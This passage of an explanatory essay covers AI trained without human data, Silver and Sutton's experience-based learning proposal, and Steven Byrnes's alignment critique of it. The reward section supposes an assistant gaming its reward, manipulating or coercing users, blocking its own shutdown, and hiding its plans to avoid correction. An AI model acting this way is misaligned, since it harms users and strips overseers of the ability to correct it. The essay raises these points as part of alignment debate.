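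### How much of it is human

A predictor could reach some of these scores with little understanding. The DNA file uses upper- and lower-case versions of the four bases, which makes eight symbols, so a predictor that used only this fact would need 3 bits per byte. Lower case commonly marks repetitive stretches, so the case tends to stay the same for long runs. A predictor that also used this pattern would need only about 2 bits, so the learner's score of 2.29 can be reached without any knowledge of biology. On web text, 5.34 bits corresponds to choosing among about 40 equally likely characters. A predictor could probably reach that score by counting the characters that had already appeared in the passage.

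After reading enough examples of strings and their reversals, the learners reversed new strings almost perfectly without further training. They did about as well at looking up values in a list they had just read. When shown pairs of numbers with their sums, they correctly gave the last four binary digits of a new sum after about four examples and the first four after about eight. Learners trained on random programs showed little of this ability.

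Human knowledge still helped on the kinds of data it applied to. The researchers trained another set of learners on strings from randomly generated grammars, which have the nested phrases typical of language. These learners did better than the self-play learners on text and code, but worse on images, music and speech.

The self-play system also had some human help. Both networks use a transformer design that people developed for language, and the researchers added ten shortcuts for common sequences of instructions. One shortcut triples a number, and the generator's program for 1, 3, 9, 27 consists of little else. The generator still had to find that program, since 164 million random programs with the same shortcuts produced no such sequence. The researchers also tuned four training settings by checking the error on web text and DNA, so human text influenced the design even though no network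 trained on it.

None of this amounts to a human model. A learner can predict human-written web pages, code and melodies somewhat better than chance by exploiting repetition, which is just as common in data that nobody wrote. Cowsik and colleagues themselves say that facts about a particular world have to come from interaction with it. To test for a human model, researchers might use records of people's mistakes, as with the chess engines, and check whether the learner predicts them better than it predicts equally regular sequences from another source, though there is no obvious reason to expect that it would.

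A stronger learner of this kind might still form a model of a person while it is being used. If a small network can work out addition from eight examples, a far more capable one might work out someone's habits from a long record of their choices. Training without human data limits the information a system has about people at the start, but not what it can later infer from their behavior.

### "Zero data" that starts from a language model

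*Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a language model that invents small programming tasks, checks them by running the code, and trains on solving them. The model has to predict a program's output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. "Zero data" means that nobody supplies the tasks or the answers.

However, the algorithm's first requirement is a "Pretrained base LLM", a large language model already trained on a huge amount of human text. This model also writes the first tasks. If researchers found human concepts or a model of people in the finished system, they couldn't tell whether self-play had produced them, because the base model might already have contained them. AlphaGo Master similarly learned from human games before it began to play itself.

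Removing the pretraining alone wouldn't give a cleaner experiment, because a network with random parameters would almost never write valid code and so would have no tasks to practise on. Cowsik and colleagues avoided this problem by using a language in which every program runs. They note that most earlier self-play work with language models starts from a pretrained model, and name one exception, a 2024 system for formal mathematics by Poesia and colleagues.

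A program that generates most of its own training data may still be shaped by human examples. DeepMind's theorem-prover AlphaProof began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more. Humans wrote only about one in a thousand of these proofs, but theirs came first and may have influenced everything the program tried afterwards.

### The plan to learn everything from experience

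*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) uses AlphaProof as one of its examples. It argues that imitating people is unlikely to produce superhuman ability in many important subjects, and that AI systems should learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error to maximise a reward).

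In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton accept that game engines never moved from simulation to reality, where problems are open-ended and the reward is unclear. They propose taking rewards from measurements of the world. A health assistant might learn from its user's resting heart rate and hours of sleep, and a system that designs materials might learn from their measured strength. If an expert instead judges each proposal before anyone has tried it, they argue, the system can't find good ideas that the expert fails to appreciate.

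Silver and Sutton's proposal allows training to involve people. They point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, even though people are part of that experience, and they expect a small amount of human data to guide a large amount of independent learning.

Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, has the stricter aim of building a system with no pretraining and no human examples to imitate. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by its investor Sequoia Capital, describes a "superlearner" that will discover all knowledge, from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, through its own experience "in a world built to teach it".

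David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion (Kahn 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*). It was Europe's largest seed round to date. In June, when it still had no product, the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power (Stanciuc 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). In September it confirmed that six people had joined as "cofounders". Four came from DeepMind, including three who had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. The funding and hiring show that serious people expect the approach to work, but they are not evidence that it does.

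Sutton is pursuing the idea separately at Oak Lab, which he founded with Khurram Javed in July 2026 after leaving the startup Keen Technologies. The lab's goal is an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain, according to Constantin (2026) in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. In Sequoia Capital's October podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the founders call synthetic data "a big mistake" and argue that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator.

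If they are right, a purpose-built world is a poor place to learn about the real one. The objection seems to apply both to Ineffable's plan, as Sequoia describes it, and to training on computer programs. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones gives the objection some support, since the engine trained on a perfect simulator of Go and still didn't encounter all the positions it would later face.

### A reward that stands in for people's wishes

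A general assistant would need a reward that reflects what its user wants. Silver and Sutton suggest that a second network could produce this reward. If a user asks to get fitter, that network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a single number for the assistant to maximise. The network would then adjust the combination based on how satisfied the user reports being.

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, expects this to fail. Byrnes works full time on how to give such agents safe motives, and he agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably come from this kind of learning. He objects that an agent can increase its reward without doing what the user meant. The first program trained to beat KataGo did something similar by winning through a quirk of the scoring rules. A fitness assistant could attach the step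 counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise and prevent them from switching the assistant off. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward gives the agent a reason to manipulate or coerce the user into reporting satisfaction.

He thinks adjusting the combination doesn't help if every available combination would be dangerous for a powerful agent to maximise. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he adds that programmers have to write reward functions in code rather than state their wishes in ordinary language.

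Byrnes also thinks that human data provides a protection these agents would lack. A language model learns to produce what people write, so it inherits many of their habits, including ordinary kindness. An agent that learns purely from rewards may come to understand people very well, but that understanding doesn't make it care about what they want. This complicates the case for avoiding human models, because the text that teaches a system to predict people may also teach it to behave decently.

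Silver and Sutton had anticipated part of the objection. They argue that people can often correct a bad reward step by step. In the standard example of a system that uses up the planet to make paperclips, they say the reward would change as soon as people showed concern. They compare this to how people set goals for one another and revise them when someone exploits a loophole. They concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They add that experiments in the physical world take time, which may slow any runaway improvement. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver says that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that the problem needs an enormous amount of research.

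Byrnes accepts that trial and error works for today's agents. The dispute is over agents that can plan well enough to foresee the correction. Such an agent, if it wanted more paperclips, would have a reason to hide its plans or prevent the change, and Silver and Sutton don't explain how their scheme would stop it. Byrnes goes too far when he treats a callous agent as nearly certain, since he argues from how the algorithms work and has no experiment on a system of this kind. But a serious possibility is enough to show that gradual correction isn't a sufficient plan.

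### What carries over from the game engines

Systems trained without human examples seem able to rediscover useful knowledge outside board games too, within limits. The value of a queen follows from the rules of chess, and AlphaZero found it. Copying and arithmetic help predict many kinds of programs, and Cowsik's learners picked them up. But a system can get English vocabulary only from people, because it doesn't follow from any rule. The same is true of a group's choice among equally good conventions, which is what DORA lacked in Diplomacy.

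AlphaZero's training loop is harder to transfer to open-ended tasks because it relied on an exact simulator. A health assistant, for example, can't replay a month of someone's life. Silver and Sutton propose that it should learn a world model, which predicts the consequences of its actions, and use that model to plan. Planning against an imperfect model has risks, as when Ataraxos's search exploited quirks of its own move network.

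General assistants trained without human data will probably still learn to model people. Ordinary self-play didn't reward knowledge of people, but Leela's odds training did, and a health assistant's reward would depend on its user at every step. Silver and Sutton expect such an assistant's world model to predict future conversations with its user, which would make it a human model even if the assistant started from random parameters and never trained on human text. Training without human data is more likely to produce a system with no model of people when the task and reward don't involve people either, as in proving theorems or predicting the output of programs.
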